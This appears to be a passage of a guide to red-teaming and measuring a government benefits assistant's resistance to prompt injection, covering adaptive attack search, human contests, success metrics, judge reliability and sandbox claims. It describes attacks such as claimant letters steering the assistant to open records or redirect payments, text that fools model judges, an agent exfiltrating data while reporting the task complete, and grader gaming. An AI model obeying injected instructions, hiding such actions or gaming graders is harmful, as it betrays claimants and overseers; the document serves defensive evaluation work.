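A fixed list of attacks goes out of date quickly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), says that by mid-2025 the standard public attacks no longer worked on the leading models. Public test sets also contain mistakes, and CAISI spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo. The agency learns fairly little if the assistant passes this stage, but a failure is a serious problem because anyone can look up the attack.

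### Automated search

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker redesigns to beat a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop of four steps. For the benefits assistant, the loop would work like this:

1. **Propose.** An attacking model writes several versions of a claimant's letter.
2. **Score.** Software gives each letter to the assistant and rates how close it came to the goal. A letter that made the assistant open the victim's record would score higher than one it ignored.
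3. **Select.** The software keeps the most promising letters.
4. **Update.** The attacking model studies what happened and writes the next batch.

The loop stops when a letter succeeds or the budget of attempts runs out.

Testers have to state that budget and what the attacker could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. At the next, the attacker sees the probabilities behind the model's answers, and at the lowest, only the answers. With an agent, testers should also record whether the attacker could read its reasoning and tool requests.

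Adapting the attack can change the result completely, as these success rates show:

| Target | Known attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 11% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence (Nasr and colleagues) | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro behind PIGuard (Nasr and colleagues) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence (Nasr and colleagues) | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign with Spotlighting (Nasr and colleagues) | 1% | 99% |

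The first row comes from CAISI's hijacking study, published in January 2025, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The testers designed the new attacks by hand on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on others they had set aside. This was sensible because the attacks might otherwise have relied on some peculiarity of the tasks used to design them.

Nasr and colleagues automated much of the work. They chose twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some defences reworded the model's instructions. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Others, such as MetaSecAlign, trained the model on examples of attacks. The rest put a filter around the model or set a check that was meant to be hidden from attackers. The adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more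 than 90% of the time.

The search against AgentDojo allowed 800 attempts per scenario but usually needed far fewer. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. An agency that pays for every run of its assistant may get better value by running several shorter searches from different starting points instead of one very long search.

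Scoring is the weak point of this stage. If the software reports only success or failure, the attacking model gets no information about which failures were close, and its search is little better than guesswork. Awarding points for partial progress provides that information, but the model may learn to collect points without getting closer to a successful attack. In one of the experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason. The benefits agency could use partial scores to guide the search but count an attack as successful only when it reaches the goal in the threat model.

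### Human red teaming

People can notice things about a workplace that a scoring program leaves out. A former fraud investigator might know, for example, that caseworkers rarely question a change of bank account just after a bereavement. The human stage should therefore include people who know the agency's work as well as people who know how to attack language models.

Public competitions provide most of the evidence on what skilled human attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month-long contest held by the security firm Gray Swan in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to engage in every kind of behaviour the contest had forbidden.

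Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The models tested are now old, but the difference is a good reason for the benefits agency's red team to spend more time on uploaded documents than on what a caseworker might type.

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a harder contest in which contestants also had to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests because people keep inventing new attacks after models have learned to resist the known ones.

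A benefits agency can hardly invite hundreds of strangers to study its fraud controls. It may not need to, because a few contestants contributed far more than their share. Four each supplied a family of attacks that worked on several models with only small changes, and one family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The agency would probably learn more from three or four people that skilled than from a large group of beginners.

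Nasr and colleagues also compared human contestants with an automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because up to 500 people took part but the search had only one run at each scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. By October 2025, when the paper appeared, a good automated search was about as effective as a strong individual, but less effective than a large group.

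Human testing is expensive. Prizes alone came to $171,800 in the spring 2025 contest, $40,000 in the late 2025 one and $20,000 in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. Someone also has to judge the entries. In the spring contest, AI systems made the first decision and experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals. An agency with a small team should let the software find the easier attacks first, so that people don't spend their two weeks on them.

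### Repeating the campaign after fixes

Suppose the red team discovers that the assistant trusts any text laid out like one of the agency's internal notes. The vendor adds a filter that blocks this layout, and every letter in the red team's collection now fails. The fix may still be worthless, because an attacker could get the assistant to trust a letter with a different layout.

The agency should therefore repeat the automated search against the repaired assistant as well as replay the old attacks. It could also show the vendor only half the successful letters and keep the rest for the repeat test. If the fix stops the first half but not the second, the vendor has blocked particular letters without removing the weakness. The agency should run each letter several times, because even a good attack doesn't work every time. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks from its late 2025 contest on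 the models they had originally beaten, many failed.

Some fixes achieve very little. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with a task instead of replacing it. Adding Spotlighting reduced their success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did not harm ordinary work, so it may be worth having, but most of the attacks that succeeded without it would still succeed against an agency that relied on it.

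Training on attacks can help more if the attacks keep changing. SecurityWeek reports that when Google tested its defences for Gemini 2.0 against adaptive attacks, the attack success rate rose in 16 of 24 cases. For Gemini 2.5, Google used automated red teaming to generate new attacks and trained the model to ignore them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did badly in the tests by Nasr and colleagues and in the late 2025 contest. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

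Limiting what the assistant can do may stay effective for longer than changing how it reads. If the record search covers only the claimant's household, no wording in a letter can make the assistant open a stranger's record. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences that work on a similar principle, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Their attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences in most of the scenarios. But these designs suit fewer tasks, because an agent sometimes has to read a document before it knows what to do. The agency would have to run the baseline again to find out how many household cases the narrower search gets wrong.

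### Whether newer models resist better

Leading models have become much harder to attack with known methods. The Decoder reported that in Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on the external prompt injection benchmark.

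Reported attack success rates were higher a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Those figures may come from a different set of attacks, so they can't be used to calculate the exact improvement.

The setting makes a large difference. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. A vendor that advertises a model's best result should have to say whether the test setting resembled the place where the model will be used, such as a benefits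 office.

According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held its contest at least five times in 2026. The human attackers may be running out of ideas. Kurakin and colleagues say that fewer than 1% of the attacks collected from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

They then showed that better software could find new ones. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents post notes for one another, compare their best attempts and share a budget of 320 attempts per scenario. They attacked models in 100 invented scenarios, each with a legitimate task and an unrelated action for the attacker to trigger. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the results were:

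| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. Three weaker Gemini models all failed to break Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A sandbox that still uses last year's attacking model may therefore pass an assistant that this year's model would break.

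Two features of the experiment probably make the danger look greater than it is. Google switched off the defences that normally protect its Gemini models, and the attacker's actions were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading. A model might follow an instruction like that but refuse to change a stranger's bank details. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to find out whether a model obeys the wrong person even when nothing looks dangerous, and they point out that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful result.

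They also ran a smaller test on AgentDojo with Google's surrounding defences switched on. Using a weaker attacking model and only 25 attempts per scenario, they broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. An open-source attack tool succeeded in 2. Six in 80 is a much lower rate, but still too high for an assistant that reads thousands of letters a week.

### How many attempts to allow

OpenAI's warning that a large budget can exaggerate a weakness should be taken seriously, because attackers in these experiments have advantages that a claimant lacks. Contestants in Gray Swan's late 2025 competition could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* therefore treats its success rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind. Nasr and colleagues gave their software the filters' confidence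 scores, whereas the benefits agency's claimants see only the explanation in their online account. Claimants may also alert a caseworker if an attempt fails, a risk that testers don't face.

But real attackers can retry too. CAISI repeated five hijacking attacks 25 times each without changing them, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% because a model doesn't respond the same way every time. The benefits agency accepts five documents a day from each claimant, so one person could make 320 attempts in 64 days, and a fraud ring with ten accounts could make that many in a week.

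An attacker can also practise on a different model. After the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan tried the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. An upload limit would not stop someone who spent months attacking a strong public model at home and then sent the agency a single letter.

Attackers also carry what they learn from one victim to the next. In one test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues' software started every scenario with no record of what had worked before, and it succeeded in 65% of them within 150 attempts. When they let it save and reuse successful strategies, it succeeded in 95%. A dishonest adviser who handles many clients' claims could learn in much the same way.

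The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the test. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. An agency needs to know both. It could first search with many attempts and full access to the assistant's logs, to find as many weaknesses as possible, and then try again with five uploads a day and only the explanations to go on. If the first search succeeds and the second fails, the attacker's ignorance gives the agency some protection, but the agency should still fix the weakness because an employee could leak the missing information. The report should give results for several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 320, so that readers can choose the one closest to what the attacker they fear could make.

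### Images, sensor readings and forecasts

Many government systems don't take instructions. The benefits office's document sorter classifies scanned pages, and an electricity forecaster estimates demand from weather readings. An attacker can't give these models orders, so the main attack is to feed them misleading input.

Testers can write the hunt for one as a search problem. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the correct answer and *f* the model. The attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes the error *L* as large as possible while keeping every part of the change within a limit *ε*:

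maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

For a scanned payslip, each *δᵢ* is the change in one dot's brightness, and *ε* is small enough that a person wouldn't notice. With access to the model's weights, software can calculate whether making each dot lighter or darker would increase the error. It then changes all the dots slightly, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Nasr and colleagues note that software does this much better than people can. Language is harder to attack this way because a word can't be made slightly larger, and changing one word may alter the meaning unpredictably.

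The campaign has the same stages, but the details differ. The baseline is the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and the known attacks are images or readings that other testers have already altered. For the automated search, testers have to choose a realistic *ε*. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, an attacker could shift its reading by that much without being noticed, but a ten-degree shift would probably trigger an alarm. People are still useful for practical questions, such as whether an altered payslip still works after it is printed and scanned.

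A successful attack also has to be defined differently for a demand forecast than for a document sorter. The sorter is either right or wrong, but a forecast can be slightly wrong every day without causing trouble. A utility should measure how many megawatts an attack adds to the forecast error and how large the error can get before the grid operator would run short of power.

Many of the tools for such tests came from GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2021, DARPA released a testbed called Armory, which let researchers run repeatable attacks on a defence and vary the scenario (DARPA, 2021). Armory used an existing software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for attacks including misleading inputs, poisoning and data extraction. DARPA also released a set of images for studying adversarial patches,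 which are patterns placed in a real scene to confuse object-recognition software.

The release also included "test dummies" from Google, which were defences with known faults that researchers could use to practise finding weaknesses. A shared sandbox could do the same with language models. Before accepting a red team's report that they found nothing wrong with the benefits assistant, the operator could give the team a copy with a planted weakness and see whether they find it.

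## Measuring how well a system resists attack

Suppose the testers have put 400 attack letters and 400 ordinary cases through the benefits assistant. To judge how well it resists attack, the agency needs to know the attack success rate, whether the assistant still does its job, and whether anyone would notice a successful attack.

### What to count

Five measures cover most of what the agency needs. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined the first three. The figures are invented.

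| Measure | Calculation | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that reach the attacker's goal ÷ all attempts | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Ordinary task success | Ordinary cases handled correctly ÷ all ordinary cases | 368 ÷ 400 = 92% |
| Task success under attack | Attack runs in which the assistant does the caseworker's task and causes no harm ÷ all attack runs | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% |
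| False alarm rate | Ordinary cases that a defence wrongly blocks ÷ all ordinary cases | 20 ÷ 400 = 5% |
| Time to detection | Time from the harmful action to the first alert | 4 of 12 within an hour, 3 more within a day, 5 never |

An assistant that refused every letter would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%, but its ordinary task success would also be 0%. Partial inaction is harder to spot. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes trials in which no attack succeeded, but the agent often put off financial actions because some detail was missing. The paper therefore also uses instructions that tell the agent to act more independently.

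Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, first gave each model ten trivial tasks. One small model couldn't use its tools in any of them, so Shaw classed its resistance to attack as unmeasurable rather than calling the model secure. Shaw also averages the share of attacks resisted with the share of ordinary tasks completed. The benefits assistant would score (97 + 92) ÷ 2 = 94.5. An assistant that refused everything would score 50, and so would one that did every task and obeyed every attacker, so the agency should still ask for the two rates separately.

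False alarms take up staff time. If the agency receives 4,000 harmless letters a week, a 5% rate means 200 wrongly blocked letters, and caseworkers who see that many may stop taking the alerts seriously. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per task. *LivePI* (2026) tested a defence that sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review, or 0.89%. The 899 calls came from 123 tasks, so the defence could have interrupted up to 6.5% of tasks. A stricter defence doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. When Shaw added a second model to check each of GPT-5.6 Terra's tool calls, the false alarm rate rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, and the one attack that had succeeded before still got through.

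When measuring time to detection, the agency should count only alerts from the monitors and staff it will have after deployment, because the sandbox's own monitoring may be much better. It should also list the attacks that went undetected, since leaving them out would make detection look faster than it was.

An agent may not reveal that an attack succeeded. In Shaw's one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent sent the data out and reported only that the user's task was complete. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, roughly twice its published rate. The published rate mostly excluded attacks that were evident from the agent's final answer. An agency that also wants to count attacks a caseworker might catch should ask for the higher figure.

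### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

#### Checking the environment

The most reliable method is usually to compare the test database before and after the run. If a draft contains the account number reserved for the attacker, the attack succeeded, whatever the assistant wrote about it. A program can do this check for every run, and a persuasive letter can't influence the check.

The program can still check the wrong thing. Shaw audited one set of prompt injection tests and found that 39 of its 43 attacks had never reached the agent, although the software counted them all as attempts. The software also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. In the benefits office, this would be like counting every drafted change as fraud. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the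 attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

One small model had a published rate of 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected tests, it read the hidden instructions in 41 of 43 cases and followed none of them. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks weren't adapted to it. The audit covered only one benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but they are easy to check for. Before the campaign, the operator can confirm that every letter reaches the assistant and that the scorer flags a deliberately harmful draft but not an honest one.

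The agency must also decide how to score a botched attack. Suppose the assistant follows the letter's instructions but leaves a digit out of the attacker's account number. A strict rule counts this as a failed attack because no money could move. *Render Before Reading* also reports a relaxed score that counts such attempts as successes. The strict score fits the agency's claim about payment changes, while the relaxed score shows how often the assistant tried to follow the attacker's instructions.

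Automated scoring of ordinary tasks has a similar weakness, which CAISI calls grader gaming. A model exploits a gap in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, if the scorer counts a claim as processed once its status changes to "complete", an assistant could earn the point by changing the status without reading the letter.

#### Human judges

People are better at recognising a leak that the assistant has paraphrased, but they don't always agree. In the international exercise on testing agents, Seah and colleagues found cases in which one annotator saw harm and another didn't. Some annotators forced a pass-or-fail verdict where others marked the case as impossible to assess. The tasks themselves were also open to interpretation, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

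The benefits agency could have two caseworkers score the same sample separately, settle their disagreements and write down the resulting rules before anyone scores the rest. The caseworkers shouldn't see a model's verdict before giving their own. The exercise kept those verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

#### Model judges

Another language model can read thousands of drafts cheaply, but it makes more mistakes than a human does. Seah and colleagues compared two model judges with human annotators in several languages. One disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, the agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

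*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on jailbreak results and found the judges only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, since they were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed.

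Attackers can also deliberately fool a judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) added harmless-looking text around harmful answers and changed the verdicts of general-purpose models 57% to 100% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injected instruction strong enough to hijack the agent may also hijack the judge that reads its output.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. Let *α* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate will be:

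reported rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

When few attacks succeed, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of the failures can report more false successes than real ones. Suppose the true success rate against the benefits assistant is 3%, and the judge flags 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. The reported rate is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 7.6%, more than twice the true rate. Of roughly 30 flagged attacks, about 19 would be false.

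The same judge may also treat two products differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge still scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For the benefits assistant, caseworkers could read all 30 flagged drafts and a random sample of the others, separately for each vendor.

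### What zero successes can show

If no attack succeeds, the true rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If all 300 attempted attacks fail, that rules out success rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself. With 30 attempts, the limit would be about 10%.

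The usual textbook margin of error isn't useful here, because it comes out as zero when there are no successes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Shaw instead uses the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 0% to 8.2% for no successes in 43 attempts.

### Repeated attempts

A small chance per attempt can become a large one for a persistent attacker. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

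1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The benefits agency could therefore test 300 letters, see every attack fail, and still have a product that such an attacker would probably beat.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An average of 1% could also mean that one letter in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, someone who picked one letter at random and sent it 100 times would have a 1% chance of success, while someone who sent all 100 letters would be certain to succeed. The agency should therefore keep the results of repeated runs separate for each letter.

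Attempts from an automated search aren't independent either, because the software learns from each failure. For that stage, reporting the share of scenarios broken within a stated budget is better than putting the individual attempts into these formulas.

### Comparing two products

Suppose the agency tests two vendors' assistants with 400 attacks each. Product A fails 12 times and product B 24 times, so their rates are 3% and 6%. If all the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

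√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.46 percentage points

The 95% interval is the 3-point difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points. It just excludes zero, so the agency has some evidence that A is better.

#### When the attacks are related

Testers who need 400 attack letters usually write variants of a smaller set of templates. They might write 40 templates, such as a fake note from a supervisor, and make ten variants of each. If one variant works, the others from the same template are more likely to work too, so testers learn less from ten variants than from ten separate ideas.

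Let *m* be the number of variants per template and *ρ* the correlation between their results. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.3, it is:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

The 400 attempts then provide only as much information as about 108 independent ones (400 ÷ 3.7). The interval for the difference widens to roughly −2.5 to 8.5 points, which includes zero, so the test no longer supports ranking A above B.

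Testers don't have to guess the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates the standard error directly from the scores:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *sᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *s̄* is the average of the *sᵢ*. The sum covers every ordered pair of different variants from the same template. When variants from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the sum is positive and the error grows. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead repeatedly resamples whole templates.

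Testing both products with the same letters can recover some precision. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a paired calculation, which uses the difference between the two products' results on each item. If the 12 letters that beat A are all among the 24 that beat B, and the letters are unrelated, the interval narrows to about 1.3 to 4.7 points. However, if the differences had the same correlation of 0.3 within templates, this interval would widen to include zero.

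Writing more templates helps more than adding variants. The agency would need about 750 independent attempts per product, without pairing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 3% and 6%. If it kept making ten variants of each template, it would need about 2,800. The agency should calculate how many attempts it needs before booking the sandbox. Comparing more vendors also makes false differences more likely. Five products give ten possible pairs, and *evalci* adjusts for all the comparisons, including those a vendor might prefer not to report.

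The right interval also depends on what the agency wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Product A might reliably do better on these 40 templates, but the agency is buying protection against letters that haven't been written yet, and estimates of performance on those have a wider margin of error. Neither estimate shows whether the result will hold in the deployed system.

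### What makes a comparison fair

Vendors should disclose how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a jailbreak method that had 392 attempts at each request and 31% for a method that had one. A method that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts with 98% probability. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's contest, participants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

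Both vendors also need to describe the attacker's access and the product's configuration. If one vendor tested with a strict filter, it should report the false alarm rate at that setting, since the agency will get the false alarms along with the protection.

The task set needs checking by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten supposedly harmful political requests from a published jailbreak study clearly broke the AI company's policy. A vendor could similarly fill a test with letters from claimants asking to change their own bank account, which they are entitled to do.

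For an adaptive test to be fair, the attacker should have the same budget and access against each product but may write different letters for each, as a real attacker would.

### How an average can hide a severe failure

Product A has the lower overall rate, but the results look different when the agency separates the attackers' goals:

| Attacker's goal | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal another claimant's address | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
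| Redirect a stranger's payments | 1 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Redirect an adviser's client's payments | 1 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Insert an irrelevant sentence in an explanation | 0 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| All goals | 12 of 400 | 24 of 400 |

Most of A's failures reveal an address, which may be the worst harm in the threat model, while more than half of B's are a nuisance, so the agency might reasonably prefer B. But B's zero address disclosures in 100 letters don't prove that it never reveals one. If the letters came from ten templates with the same correlation as before, they provide about as much evidence as 27 independent attempts, and the upper limit on B's disclosure rate is about 10%.

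The agency could multiply each rate by a severity score and add up the results, but the ranking would then depend on how many wrong account numbers the agency considers as serious as one revealed address. Reporting the rates separately keeps that judgement visible. The number of scenarios in which a system fails at least once is also worth reporting. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% rate in Gray Swan's contest but failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

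### A template for reporting a result

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. A shared sandbox can at least require all its users to complete the same page. This example shows invented results for product A, with Wilson intervals adjusted for related letters.

| Item | Example entry |
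|---|---|
| Claim tested | A claimant or adviser who can only upload documents cannot make the assistant reveal another person's record or draft a false payment change |
| System | Product A, with the versions of its model, instructions, tools and filters; production settings |
| Differences from deployment | Attach the register |
| Attacker | Uploads documents; sees only the explanations; knows the victim's name and claim number |
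| Attacks | Fixed set of 40 templates with 10 variants each; one attempt per letter; all 400 reached the assistant |
| Scoring | Database check for payments; two caseworkers for leaks; their rate of disagreement |
| Address revealed | 10 of 100 (95% interval 3% to 27%) |
| Stranger's payments redirected | 1 of 100 (0.1% to 14%) |
| Client's payments redirected | 1 of 100 (0.1% to 14%) |
| Irrelevant sentence inserted | 0 of 100 (upper limit about 10%) |
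| Repeated attempts | Not tested; a separate search should report scenarios broken within 10, 100 and 320 attempts |
| Ordinary tasks | 368 of 400 correct without attacks; 300 of 400 correct and harmless under attack |
| False alarms | 20 of 400 ordinary cases |
| Detection of the 12 successes | 4 within an hour, 3 more within a day, 5 never |
| Excluded runs | Number and reason, including crashes |
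| Not tested | Languages other than English; attackers with inside knowledge |
| Records | Location of the full logs, with every tool call, its contents and the scorer's decision |
| Responsible people | Who ran the test, who paid for it and who checked the scores |

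## What a sandbox result shows about a deployed system, and how to decide on it

A sandbox result shows how a copy of the assistant responded to a particular set of attacks. The agency has to decide about the real assistant, which will face different attackers, different records and busier caseworkers. This difference is easy to forget when the result is a precise figure such as 3%.

### Stating the claim

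Singh and colleagues propose a standard form for claims based on a sandbox. The claim names the sandbox, the assumptions, the means of intervening and the method of measurement. It then states which property the system had, over which scenarios, and with how much uncertainty. For product A, which failed 12 of 400 attacks in the invented comparison, one such claim might read:

*In the operator's sandbox, with 5,000 fictitious records, fixed versions of every component and nobody stepping in during the runs, product A drafted a false change to a stranger's payments in response to 1 of 100 letters from ten templates (95% interval 0.1% to 14%). A database check scored every run. We assume that the register of differences is complete and that attackers know only the victim's name and claim number.*

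The agency would rather say that claimants can't use the assistant to steal payments. Singh and colleagues keep that deployment claim separate, because the measurement supports it only as far as the assumptions hold. They list six kinds of assumption, which for the benefits assistant would be roughly these:

- **Fidelity:** the copy reads documents and searches records as the deployed assistant does.
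- **Coverage:** the test letters resemble what real attackers will send.
- **Observability:** the logs capture everything relevant, including records the assistant opened but didn't mention.
- **Containment:** the test can't harm anyone outside.
- **Transfer:** what happened in the copy will also happen in service.
- **Governance:** someone has the authority to review the evidence and act on it.

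Writing down the assumptions gives critics something specific to challenge. For example, if the vendor replaced the document reader after the test, the fidelity assumption is in doubt, and the agency knows which results to recheck.

### The weakest-link rule

Reviewers then grade the evidence for each thing the claim depends on. Singh and colleagues offer 15 such dimensions, including whether others can repeat the test and whether the attacks were credible. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong. Strong requires documented measurements and records that others can check. Where nobody can tell from the evidence, the rule counts the grade as Absent. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the rule is:

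*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over every *d* in Rel(*D*)

*D* is the deployment claim, and Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions that would each invalidate the claim if they failed. Each dimension *d* has a grade *e*(*d*), and *L*(*D*) is the highest grade the claim can have, not a probability of safety. Even if every grade is Strong, the claim may still be wrong, because components can fail in combination.

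In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, testers give an agent that uses software tools a set of tasks on imitation websites or with imitation tools. The agent completes most of them, and the testers keep full records that others can use to repeat the test. This result supports only the claim that the agent can do these tasks with these tools, but someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The testers have no evidence that permission controls would restrain the agent there, so that grade is Absent and the cap is also Absent, however many tasks the agent completed.

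The same thing could happen with the benefits assistant. Suppose all 400 attack letters had failed. The agency might grade its evidence for the claim that claimants and advisers can't misuse the assistant in service like this:

| Dimension | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Full logs and a database check for every run | Strong |
| Repeatability | Fixed versions; another team could rerun the test | Strong |
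| Match with real records | 5,000 fictitious records in place of 2 million | Moderate |
| Credible attacks | 40 templates, no adaptive search | Weak |
| Evidence from service | A short pilot with honest letters only | Weak |
| Permissions in service | Nobody has compared the live accounts with the test accounts | Absent |
| **Deployment claim** | | **Absent** |

The narrower claim that the copy resisted these 400 letters could be Strong, because it depends mainly on the records of what happened. According to the table, comparing the live and test accounts would raise the cap to Weak, and this might take an afternoon. To raise it further, the agency would need both an adaptive search and better evidence from service, so running another 4,000 variants of the same letters wouldn't help.

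#### Who chooses the dimensions

Singh and colleagues derive the necessary dimensions from the threats behind the claim and any applicable standards. Reviewers may not drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. Where no standard settles which dimensions are necessary, the threat model must explain the choice, but Singh and colleagues don't say who should make it.

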